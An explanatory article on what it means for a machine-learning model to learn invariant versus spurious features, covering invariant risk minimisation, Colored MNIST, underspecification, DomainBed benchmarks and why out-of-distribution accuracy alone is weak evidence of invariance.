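# Measuring whether a model has learned invariant features, and why out-of-distribution accuracy is not enough

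## What does it mean to learn an invariant feature?

A machine-learning model predicts an answer from an input, such as the name of an animal from a photograph. An *invariant feature* is a property of the input whose relation to the answer stays the same as circumstances change. The shape of a cow is a good candidate, since an animal of that shape is a cow wherever it stands. A *spurious feature* is a property that helps the model in training, but whose relation to the answer changes from one setting to another. For example, grass in the background helps a model to guess "cow" if most of the training photographs come from farms, but how often grass and cows appear together depends on who took the pictures and where.

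The difference matters because people use models in conditions that nobody sampled in advance. The usual check is out-of-distribution accuracy, which researchers measure by leaving the data from one setting out of training and then testing the model on it. A good score can be evidence of different things depending on what "invariant" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### Cows, camels and environments

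*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its cow pictures show green pasture and most of its camel pictures show desert. The network lowers its training error with a colour rule, green for cow and beige for camel, and then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) adds that such a network can reach zero training error by applying the colour rule to most of the pictures and memorising the labels of the few that break it.

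*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real case of the cow on the beach. A commercial image-labelling service gave a photograph of a cow in a pasture the label "cow" with 99% confidence. For a photograph of a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another beach photograph, the closest label was "mammal".

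"Recognition in Terra Incognita" measured how much a classifier's error rises in new places, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. The classifier was trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested on new pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine others. The error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double. The mix of species was similar in the two groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The classifier used something tied to the location, but the experiment doesn't identify what, because lighting and camera angle changed along with the scenery.

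Each camera location is an *environment*, a setting where data is collected, with its own probability distribution over inputs and answers. A hospital, a country or a year can also be an environment. Ordinary training doesn't use information about which environment each example came from. It pools all the training data and minimises the average error, a procedure called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM).

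Arjovsky and colleagues object that pooling discards the information needed to tell grass from cows. Suppose photographers in one country took 80% of their cow pictures on grass, and photographers in another took 90%. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, so a learner trained only on the pooled pictures can improve its accuracy by using it. If the learner is also given the country each picture came from, it can detect that the link varies.

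The goal is a model that works in environments beyond those two. If $R^e(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ in environment $e$, the quantity to minimise is

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R^e(f),$$

the error in the worst environment. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains the training environments and every other environment in which the model might have to work, so nobody can compute this maximum directly.

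Which features count as invariant also depends on what someone chooses to include in the set. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) illustrate this with photographs of animals in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* If every picture in the set shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background is reliable information about the label, and a model does better to use it. If the set includes total darkness, some pictures are entirely black, and even the animal's appearance no longer has a fixed relation to the label. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher James Woodward on the general principle that anyone who calls a relation invariant has to specify under which changes it is invariant.

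### One predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) starts by splitting a model in two. A *representation* $\Phi$ turns the input into an internal description, and a final predictor $w$ turns that description into an answer. By the definition of Arjovsky and colleagues, the representation elicits an invariant predictor if a single $w$ is the best possible one in every environment at once:

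$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for all } e.$$

For the common ways of scoring errors this has a plain statistical meaning. Two of them are the squared error and the cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Under either, the best prediction for all the inputs that share a description $h$ is the average answer among them. One final predictor can then be best everywhere only if that average is the same everywhere:

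$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$, and every description $h$ that occurs in both.

We can check the definition on the two countries by coding a cow as 1 and a camel as 0. We assume that each country supplies as many camels as cows, and that in each country camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. If $\Phi$ records only the background colour, the average answer among green pictures is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. The best guess is "cow" in both, but $\Phi$ fails because the definition also depends on the probability of a cow. If $\Phi$ records the animal's shape, the average answer for cow shapes is 1 in both countries, so $\Phi$ passes.

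Some researchers, including Koyama and Yamaguchi, define an invariant feature more strictly, requiring the whole distribution of answers to match across environments, not only the average. Shalit (2022) in effect uses the same condition in *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization*, where a representation has spurious correlations if the answer still depends on the environment once the representation is known. For yes-or-no answers the two conditions are equivalent, because the average of a 0-or-1 answer is the probability of a 1. For numerical answers they can differ, as in the worked example from the IRM paper.

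That example has three quantities. $X_1$ is random with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The answer $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, and the task is to predict $Y$ with a weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$. The best weights are these:

| Inputs used | Best weights when σ² = 10 | Best weights when σ² = 20 |
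|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 on X₁, 0.909 on X₂ | 0.048 on X₁, 0.952 on X₂ |

Only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone is the same in both environments. The average of $Y$ given $X_1$ stays fixed while its spread changes, so $X_1$ meets IRM's condition but fails the stricter one. Ordinary training still strongly favors using $X_2$, because with $\sigma^2=10$, adding $X_2$ to the rule based on $X_1$ cuts the mean squared error from 10 to 0.91. But in an environment where $X_2$ is set to a million, the model with a weight of 0.909 on $X_2$ is wrong by about 900,000, while the rule that uses only $X_1$ does as well as before.

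Invariance on its own is cheap, however. In this example $Y$ averages 0 in every environment, so a representation that discards both inputs also satisfies the definition, and predicts nothing. IRM therefore minimises the total training error *subject to* the condition that one final predictor is best in every training environment. That problem is hard to solve, since each condition contains an optimisation of its own. In practice Arjovsky and colleagues minimised a simpler objective, IRMv1:

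$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the whole prediction, and $w$ is a scaling factor fixed at 1. The second term, the IRMv1 penalty, measures how fast the error in an environment would change if the factor moved slightly away from 1. It is zero when 1 is already the best factor. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary error. Shalit points out that a low penalty does not guarantee an invariant model.

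### Three things called invariance

IRM aims for a *stable relation*, meaning that the expected answer given the representation is the same in every environment. Many methods for domain adaptation, which transfers a model from an environment with labelled data to one without labels, aim instead for a *stable distribution*, where the representation takes each value equally often in both environments, whatever the answers are. In research on symmetry, invariance means an *unchanged output*, so that shifting an image, for example, does not change the prediction. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025) write this as $f(T(x))=f(x)$ in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, compared methods built on these and related ideas and found that the notions often contradict one another.

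A feature's relation to the target can stay the same across environments even when the feature's distribution changes. In the example above, $X_1$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a method that required features to have the same distribution in both would discard the only feature worth keeping.

A representation can also have the same distribution in two environments while its relation to the label differs between them. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range and 0 in the lower half. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half and 0 in the upper half. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, is correct on every input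 in both environments. Suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of inputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly, but every point has opposite labels in the two environments. Any prediction at a given point is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always sum to 1, and reducing the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

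Matching distributions can also do harm in a less contrived case, when the share of each answer changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source environment where half the answers are 1 and a target where 90% are. If a model with matched representations is accurate on the source, it has to predict 1 for about half of the target cases too. They say its accuracy on the target is at most 20%, but the limit from their own numbers is 60%, because the model could be right on all of the 50% it predicts as 1 and on the 10% whose answer is 0. That is still poor, since training on the source alone would have produced a model that also works on the target.

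Invariance can also mean that a model's output stays the same when its input is transformed. This definition doesn't involve environments or correct answers, so a model can satisfy it while relying on the wrong feature. For example, a model that calls a picture "cow" when more than half of its pixels are green is perfectly invariant to mirroring, but it relies entirely on the grass. Conversely, a model that reads digits by their shape *should* change its output when someone turns a 6 upside down, since the result is a 9.

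The two ideas coincide when the transformations change only the spurious features. Wang and Veitch discuss a system that screens photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Changing a photograph's brightness is harmless because the lighting in the clinic has no bearing on the disease, but changing the number of damaged blood vessels is not. They prove that if the transformations cover every possible state of the spurious factors, and training makes the representation invariant to all of them, the result is the best predictor that those factors cannot affect. In practice nobody has such a complete set of transformations, so methods like IRM try to get the same information from differences between environments.

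### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues needed data in which they knew the invariant feature and the spurious one. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, and gave colour the part of the grass. The recipe for each image is:

1. Assign a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the label that the model has to predict.
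3. Pick a colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), except in a fixed share of images, which get the other colour. The share is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

The label noise in step 2 limits any model that uses only the digit's shape to 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour predicts the label correctly for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall, so a model that has both features does best in training by following colour whenever the two disagree. In the test environment, colour is right only 10% of the time. A model that uses colour should therefore drop from 85% to 10% accuracy, while one that uses shape should stay at 75%.

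The 2019 results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM, shown only grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

ERM performed about as calculated. Its training accuracy was slightly above 85%, higher than any general rule could reach on these data, so the network must also have memorised some of the noisy labels. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. IRM did slightly worse than the model trained without colour, and its test accuracy varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 2.5 points, against 0.4). Some dependence on the environment also remained, since the frequency of label 1 at a given model score still differed a little between environments.

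This demonstration used data built for the purpose, in which the link between colour and label varied in training exactly as IRM requires. In 2026, Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, described the evidence for its superiority over ERM as limited. Later papers still use the dataset. *GRIT* (2025) uses the same four percentages and supplies extra pairs of images that share a digit and a label. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) presents the training images as one long sequence in which the colour rule changes halfway through.

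### The causal reading

In both of these constructions, the invariant feature helps determine the answer, and the answer helps determine the spurious feature. $X_1$ goes into $Y$, and $Y$ goes into $X_2$. The digit determines the label, up to noise, and the label determines the colour. This pattern reflects an older idea about causes, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned into a statistical method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Given the values of all the direct causes of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ stays the same when somebody intervenes on those causes or on any other variables, provided that nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself. The method uses this invariance to identify causes. It takes data collected under several conditions, finds every set of variables that predicts $Y$ in the same way under all of them, and accepts as causes only the variables that belong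 to every such set.

That method needs a list of meaningful variables, but an image consists only of pixels. IRM was an attempt to find the invariant relation without such a list. Arjovsky and colleagues count anything an intervention could produce as an environment, as long as the average of $Y$ given its direct causes does not change and the noise in $Y$ stays bounded. They state that, over all these environments, the invariant predictor is the same as the one that uses only the direct causes of $Y$ and the one with the lowest worst-environment error.

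All of this assumes that the mechanism producing the answer stays fixed. Shalit draws this assumption as a diagram for a model that diagnoses disease across hospitals. In the diagram, the hospital can influence who the patients are and what marks its scanners leave on an image, but no arrow runs from the hospital to the disease. If one hospital began to use a different diagnostic threshold, the diagram would be wrong and the argument would no longer apply.

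A subtler difficulty arises when the answer causes the input, as when diabetes damages the retina and the damage shows in the photograph. Wang and Veitch explain that in such cases the share of sick patients with visible damage stays the same across clinics, but the probability of disease given visible damage may not. If a damaged vessel is visible in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, a patient with a visibly damaged vessel has a 90% chance of disease in a clinic where half the patients are sick, but a 50% chance in a clinic where one in ten is sick. A doctor would want the model to use the damaged vessel, yet it fails IRM's condition. Wang and Veitch propose first reweighting the data so that every environment has the same share of each answer.

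It is debatable whether ordinary image recognition belongs to this troublesome class. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students who disagree about it. One cites the causality researcher Bernhard Schölkopf's view that the digit a writer has in mind causes the pixels. The other replies that people labeled most datasets by looking at the pixels, so the pixels cause the label.

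Even where the causal assumption holds, the spurious correlations must vary across the training environments while the useful relation stays the same, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states in applying IRM to text. If the photographers in both countries had taken exactly 80% of their cow pictures on grass, the grass would have met IRM's condition as well as the cow did. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the requirement mathematically. It divides an input into an invariant part, whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment, and a spurious part, whose relation to the invariant part differs between at least two environments. It then defines a measure of how far the environments shift the spurious part in different directions. When this measure is zero, the invariant part can be impossible to identify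 even with unlimited data, and a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

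## Why can a model do well in a new environment without invariant features?

A test environment, like a set of training environments, can fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature. Suppose we test a classifier that recognises cows by the grass on photographs from a third country. If photographers there also took most of their cow pictures on grass, it could get a high score, about the same as a classifier that recognises the animal's shape. Accuracy in a held-out environment is evidence of invariance only if relying on the spurious feature would have lowered accuracy there.

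Bayes' rule shows how much a score $s$ should change someone's mind. Let $I$ be the hypothesis that the model relies on the invariant feature, and $S$ the hypothesis that it relies on the spurious one. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid s)}{P(S\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid I)}{P(s\mid S)}\cdot\frac{P(I)}{P(S)}.$$

The first fraction on the right compares how likely each kind of model is to get that score. If it equals 1, the test leaves the odds unchanged, however high the score. If it is below 1, a good score is evidence *against* invariance.

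### Two rules on Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, the red and green digits from the IRM paper, we can calculate exactly how accurate two simple rules are and how often they disagree. A digit rule answers 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for the rest. A colour rule answers 1 for red and 0 for green. Let $p$ be the share of images in an environment whose colour disagrees with the label. The digit rule is right on 75% of images whatever $p$ is, and the colour rule is right on a share $1-p$. The rules disagree when exactly one of them is right. Since their mistakes are independent, this happens on a share $0.75p+0.25(1-p)=0.25+0.5p$ of the images.

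| Share p of images with a misleading colour | Digit rule | Colour rule | Images on which the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 75% | 85% | 32.5% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 10% | 70% |

The first row matches the pooled training data of the original experiment, so the colour rule scores ten points higher in a held-out environment that resembles the training data. At $p=0.25$ the rules tie, even though they disagree on 3,750 of 10,000 images, and each is right on half of those. Testing on more images from the same environment would only confirm the tie.

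Most networks probably use a bit of both features. If a model follows colour on a random fraction $r$ of the images and the digit on the others, its accuracy is

$$0.75+r\,(0.25-p).$$

At $p=0.9$, relying entirely on colour lowers accuracy by 65 points, an obvious drop. At $p=0.3$, it lowers accuracy by only 5 points, and a network that ignores colour but is slightly worse at recognising handwriting could lose as much.

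Trained networks behave in much the same way. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, trained networks with ERM and with IRM and tested them in eleven environments, from one where the colour always matched the label to one where it never did. Four of the results were:

| Share p of images with a misleading colour | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 70.3% |
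| 0.3 | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 69.9% |
| 0.9 | 16.4% | 69.6% |

The two models tie near $p=0.3$ instead of $p=0.25$ because the IRM network reached only about 70% accuracy, short of the 75% that a perfect digit rule would get. Testing only on the environment with $p=0.3$ would have shown a difference of 0.4 points between them, although one model's accuracy collapses when the colours reverse and the other's hardly changes.

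### Choosing the wrong model

People choose between models by their held-out scores, so a poorly chosen test environment can lead them to pick the worse model. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) constructed such a case in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*. They held out each of three Colored MNIST environments in turn and trained on the other two. ERM beat IRM on the held-out environment every time, yet IRM had the better worst-environment accuracy. Holding out each environment in turn, a common precaution, can't help when the spurious feature works well in all of them.

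A second experiment shows the same problem among models trained with the same method. Ye and colleagues trained on environments with $p=0$ and $p=0.1$, then tested at $p=0.2$ or $p=0.3$. They used IRM and risk extrapolation, a related method that penalises differences in error between environments. They ran each method 500 times at each of five penalty weights between 0 and 1,000. Raising the weight improved worst-environment accuracy, but at $p=0.2$ it lowered held-out accuracy, so choosing the model with the highest held-out accuracy meant choosing the one that relied most on colour.

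The result at $p=0.3$ is more surprising. The digit rule should be more accurate there, by 75% to 70%, but the model with the smallest nonzero penalty weight, 50, had the highest held-out accuracy. That model's worst-environment accuracy was below 50%, so it did worse than guessing in at least one environment. It probably had the highest held-out accuracy because the networks with stronger penalties fell short of the ideal 75%, as IRM's did in the experiment by Eastwood and colleagues.

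Ye and colleagues explain these results by the distance between the test environment and the environment where the model does worst. Their example is a collection of cow pictures from grassland, woods and forests. These count as three environments, but all three are green, so a model that looks for green does well whichever one is held out. Cows in the desert are the hard case, and the collection has few or none. (Ye and colleagues also propose an index of how differently the training environments pull on a model's final predictor.)

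Small gaps between methods also need careful interpretation. Zhou and colleagues trained on 2,000 images from their version of Colored MNIST and reported out-of-distribution accuracies of 90.0% for ERM, 91.0% for IRM and 93.0% for a reference network that saw only grey images. The grey-image score is far above the original task's 75% limit, so the labels here must be cleaner. Cleaner labels make the digit a much better guide, which makes ERM more likely to use it. ERM's three-point deficit is therefore not good evidence that it had almost learned to ignore colour.

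Zhou and colleagues specify how much the link between colour and label varies across their training environments, but not how often colour is misleading in the test, so we can't calculate how much relying on colour should have lowered accuracy. Their worst-group accuracy, the lowest score among groups of test images, separates the methods better. When the training environments differed more from one another, IRM beat ERM by 2.5 points overall (94.5% to 92.0%) and by 8 points on the worst group (84.0% to 76.0%).

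### Equal scores, different models

In the original Colored MNIST, ERM relies on colour because colour gives the higher training accuracy. A model can also pick up a spurious feature when nothing in the training data favours it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.

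One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The early case counts determine this difference, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day. But by the standard formula, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. In their simulations, the arbitrary starting value for the fitting determined the fitted $\beta$ and $D$, and models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

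They found something similar in neural networks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes a run's random choices. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places, but pairs of networks still gave different answers for 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

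A network's ordinary score barely predicted how it would do on corrupted images, partly because the 50 ordinary scores were so similar. The weak correlations between the corruption tests matter more, because the networks varied considerably on some of those tests, yet a network's rank on one type of corruption poorly predicted its rank on another. If each corruption counts as a new environment, success in one is weak evidence of success in another, at least among models trained by the same procedure.

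An experiment on language comes closer than pixelation to showing which features a network has learned. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for a gender shortcut, D'Amour and colleagues had each version rate how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" was to the same sentence about a woman and about a man. They then measured how closely the gap between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each profession, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. Versions with nearly the same score on the main task therefore differed widely in how much they relied on a stereotype.

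The medical case is closest to the hospital example. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training. On each of four familiar camera types, two of the copies had almost identical calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that was absent from training, so testing on the familiar cameras couldn't have shown which copy to trust on the new one.

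These models date from 2020, but variation between training runs is still a problem in medical imaging. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical test of whether one model outperforms another. In its simulations, the extra variation raises the amount of evidence needed for such a claim. For invariance, this means that a score applies only to the trained network that was tested, because the same method may produce a model that relies on shape in one run and one that relies on texture in the next.

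### Low scores with the right features

A low score can mislead too. If annotators in a new environment flipped 40% of the Colored MNIST labels instead of 25%, the accuracy of a model that follows the digit rule would drop from 75% to 60%. The relation between the digit and the recorded label would have changed, but not the relation between the digit and the correct label, so the model would be no worse than before.

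A model can also use the right feature but learn the wrong formula for it. Suppose that $y=x^2$ in every environment, and that the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line through these data is $y=x-\tfrac16$, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. In an environment where $x=3$, it predicts 2.83, but the answer is 9. The model uses only the invariant feature, and it fails because its training data had no inputs that large. The low scores on pixelated photographs are similarly ambiguous, because heavy pixelation removes detail that even a model with the right features would need.

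The extreme case is a model that ignores its input. It meets IRM's condition, but its output carries no information about the label. If half the labels are 1, it is right about half the time. The colour rule also scores 50% when $p=0.5$, so accuracy in that environment can't distinguish a model that relies entirely on colour from one that ignores its input.

Zhou and colleagues meet the same difficulty in their theory, where many features are invariant but predict nothing. They therefore rate a candidate feature $V$ by

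$$S(V)=A(V)-\lambda T(V).$$

Here $A$ measures how well the feature predicts the answer, and $T$ is the largest squared difference in the feature's covariance with the answer between any two environments. A useless feature can make $T$ zero, but it does not increase $A$. The constant $\lambda$ must be large enough that a spurious feature's penalty from $T$ exceeds its gain from $A$.

### When unstable features help

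Accuracy can still be the right thing to measure. If a hospital will use a model only on its own patients and scanners, its doctors need to know the model's accuracy on a fresh sample of those patients. Ye and colleagues accept that some problems don't call for invariant features, for example when the unstable features stay strongly linked to the answer in every environment where the model will be used, or when the aim is good average accuracy instead of good worst-case accuracy.

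The Colored MNIST rules illustrate that choice. Suppose most of a model's future cases come from an environment with $p=0.15$ and the remaining fraction $q$ come from one with $p=0.9$. The colour rule's average accuracy is then $0.85-0.75q$, which is higher than the digit rule's 75% as long as $q$ is below about 13%. The colour rule is the better choice for someone who cares about the average and is confident that reversals are rare, but not for someone who can't tolerate 10% accuracy in any environment.

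This argument assumes that people know where the model will be used, can collect labelled examples there, and can count on conditions staying the same. Using the model can change those conditions. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink was an excellent predictor in the collected images. In the clinic, doctors would use the model to help make that judgement, before they had drawn any marks. A test on more images from the same archive would have given the model a high score for relying on the ink.

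Eastwood and colleagues make a stronger case for unstable features, arguing that they can help even in a new environment without labels. When $p=0.9$ on Colored MNIST, anyone who knew that the colours had reversed could answer 0 for red and 1 for green and be right 90% of the time, against 75% for the digit rule. Their method discovers the reversal from unlabelled images. It starts with a stable model, meaning one that relies only on invariant features, and uses it to guess the label $\hat Y$ of each image. It then looks at how often the guess is 1 among images of each colour, and corrects for the guesses' known error rates:

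$$\Pr[Y=1\mid X_U]=\frac{\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid X_U]+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}.$$

$X_U$ is the unstable feature, here colour. $\epsilon_0$ is the share of correct guesses among images whose true label is 0, and $\epsilon_1$ is the same share for label 1. Both are 0.75 if the digit rule supplies the guesses. The paper draws its guesses at random from the stable model's probabilities, but the digit rule keeps the arithmetic simple. Only 10% of the red images have label 1, so the guess is 1 for $0.1\times0.75+0.9\times0.25=30\%$ of them. The formula then gives $(0.30+0.75-1)/0.5=0.1$, the true share of red images with label 1.

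The last step adds the log-odds from the two features and subtracts the overall log-odds of label 1, which are zero when the labels are balanced. For a red 7, the digit alone gives label 1 a probability of 75% and the colour alone gives it 10%. Together they give it 25%, so the adapted model predicts 0.

In the experiment with reversed colours, this method reached 88.1%, compared with 69.7% for IRM and 89.9% for a network trained on labelled images from the test environment. However, Eastwood and colleagues used some labelled test data to choose the settings, as is usual with this dataset. The gain also depends on colour being informative, since at $p=0.5$ the method scored 69.2%, slightly below IRM. On images of lymph-node tissue from a hospital outside the training set, it scored 90.3%, while ERM and IRM both scored 90.2%.

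The adapted model beats IRM on the reversed colours because it relies on the spurious feature. If we measured invariance by accuracy there, we would wrongly rank the adapted model above IRM.

The method's guarantee depends on several conditions. The stable feature must keep the same relation to the label in the new environment and help predict the label there. The stable model's probabilities must be accurate, and there must be plenty of unlabelled data. The stable and unstable features must also be independent among examples with the same label. This last condition may be stricter than necessary, since the method still scored 88.6% on artificial data that violated it, compared with 69.6% for IRM.

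The quality of the stable model seems to matter more. Eastwood and colleagues trained it with four different penalties. Three produced stable models with accuracies between 69.0% and 72.5% on the reversed colours, and adaptation raised all three to about 88%. The fourth produced a stable model with 67.0% accuracy, and adaptation raised this only to 77.0%, with much more variation between runs.

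## Do the standard benchmarks test for invariance?

Most researchers compare methods on shared collections of datasets instead of building their own test environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the best-known collection for this problem. *Domain generalization* is the usual name for training on several environments and then predicting in a new one.

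### DomainBed

The first release had seven image datasets. In each, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out one environment, trained on the rest, measured accuracy on the one they had left out, and repeated this for every environment. They compared ERM with eight methods designed for the task, including IRM. Each method has settings that someone must choose, such as IRM's penalty weight, and they tried three ways of choosing them:

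- *Training-environment validation* sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the settings with the highest accuracy there.
- *Leave-one-environment-out validation* holds out each training environment in turn and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on them.
- *Oracle selection* picks the settings with the highest accuracy on images from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, and they limited each method to 20 tries.

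They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which took 45,900 trained networks. With training-environment validation, the results for ERM and IRM were:

| Dataset | What changes between environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour matches the label | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| VLCS | Which older photo collection the picture comes from | 77.4% | 78.1% |
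| PACS | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product picture or photo | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to quick drawings | 41.2% | 35.7% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 66.0% |

However they chose the settings, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Their ERM also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and careful tuning explain this, and note that the same changes might improve rival methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarizes the lesson by saying that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

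Colored MNIST is the exception, and it is the only one of the seven datasets built so that a spurious correlation reverses. With oracle selection, which uses test data to choose a model's settings, IRM scored 70.2% on it and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM's oracle average was about 1.8 points below ERM's. IRM helped on Colored MNIST only with oracle selection, because colour improves accuracy in the training environments and validation there can't find the settings that worked.

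These results may mean that ERM already learns invariant features from realistic images, or that the realistic datasets don't penalise a model for using spurious ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned the datasets, observing that outside Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label a given image should have. They asked why anyone would expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, and suggested data from different hospitals or cities as a more realistic test.

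### Accuracy on the line

A pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues named *accuracy on the line* in 2021 seemed to support the first reading. Across many models, accuracy on shifted data rises almost linearly with accuracy on ordinary test data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, restate the definition as

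$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f))\right|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every model } f.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is accuracy on ordinary test data (ID stands for "in-distribution"), $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is accuracy on the shifted data, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed distance from the line. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. This spreads out accuracies close to 100%. Models that do better on ordinary data also do better on shifted data if $a$ is positive, and worse if it is negative.

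Many researchers found the positive slope reassuring. Models that rely more on a harmful spurious feature should be more accurate on ordinary data and less accurate on shifted data. If hundreds of models instead show shifted accuracy rising with ordinary accuracy, such features would seem to be rare in practice, and improving ordinary accuracy would be the best way to improve shifted accuracy.

The way Colored MNIST is built shows why this doesn't follow. In an environment where colour points to the wrong label on a fraction $p=0.2$ of the images, models that rely more on colour are more accurate, as they are on data like the training data. If we plot accuracy in that environment against accuracy on data like the training data, models that differ only in how much they rely on colour lie on an upward-sloping line. At $p=0.9$, the line slopes down, with accuracy in the new environment falling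 from 75% to 10% as reliance on colour increases.

Even at $p=0.9$, the slope depends on which models we compare. Suppose every model follows colour on 20% of the images, but their accuracy at reading digits ranges from 60% to 75%. Their ordinary accuracy then ranges from 65% to 77%, and their accuracy with reversed colours from 50% to 62%. The models lie exactly on an upward-sloping line, although relying on colour lowers each one's accuracy in the reversed environment by at least 10 points.

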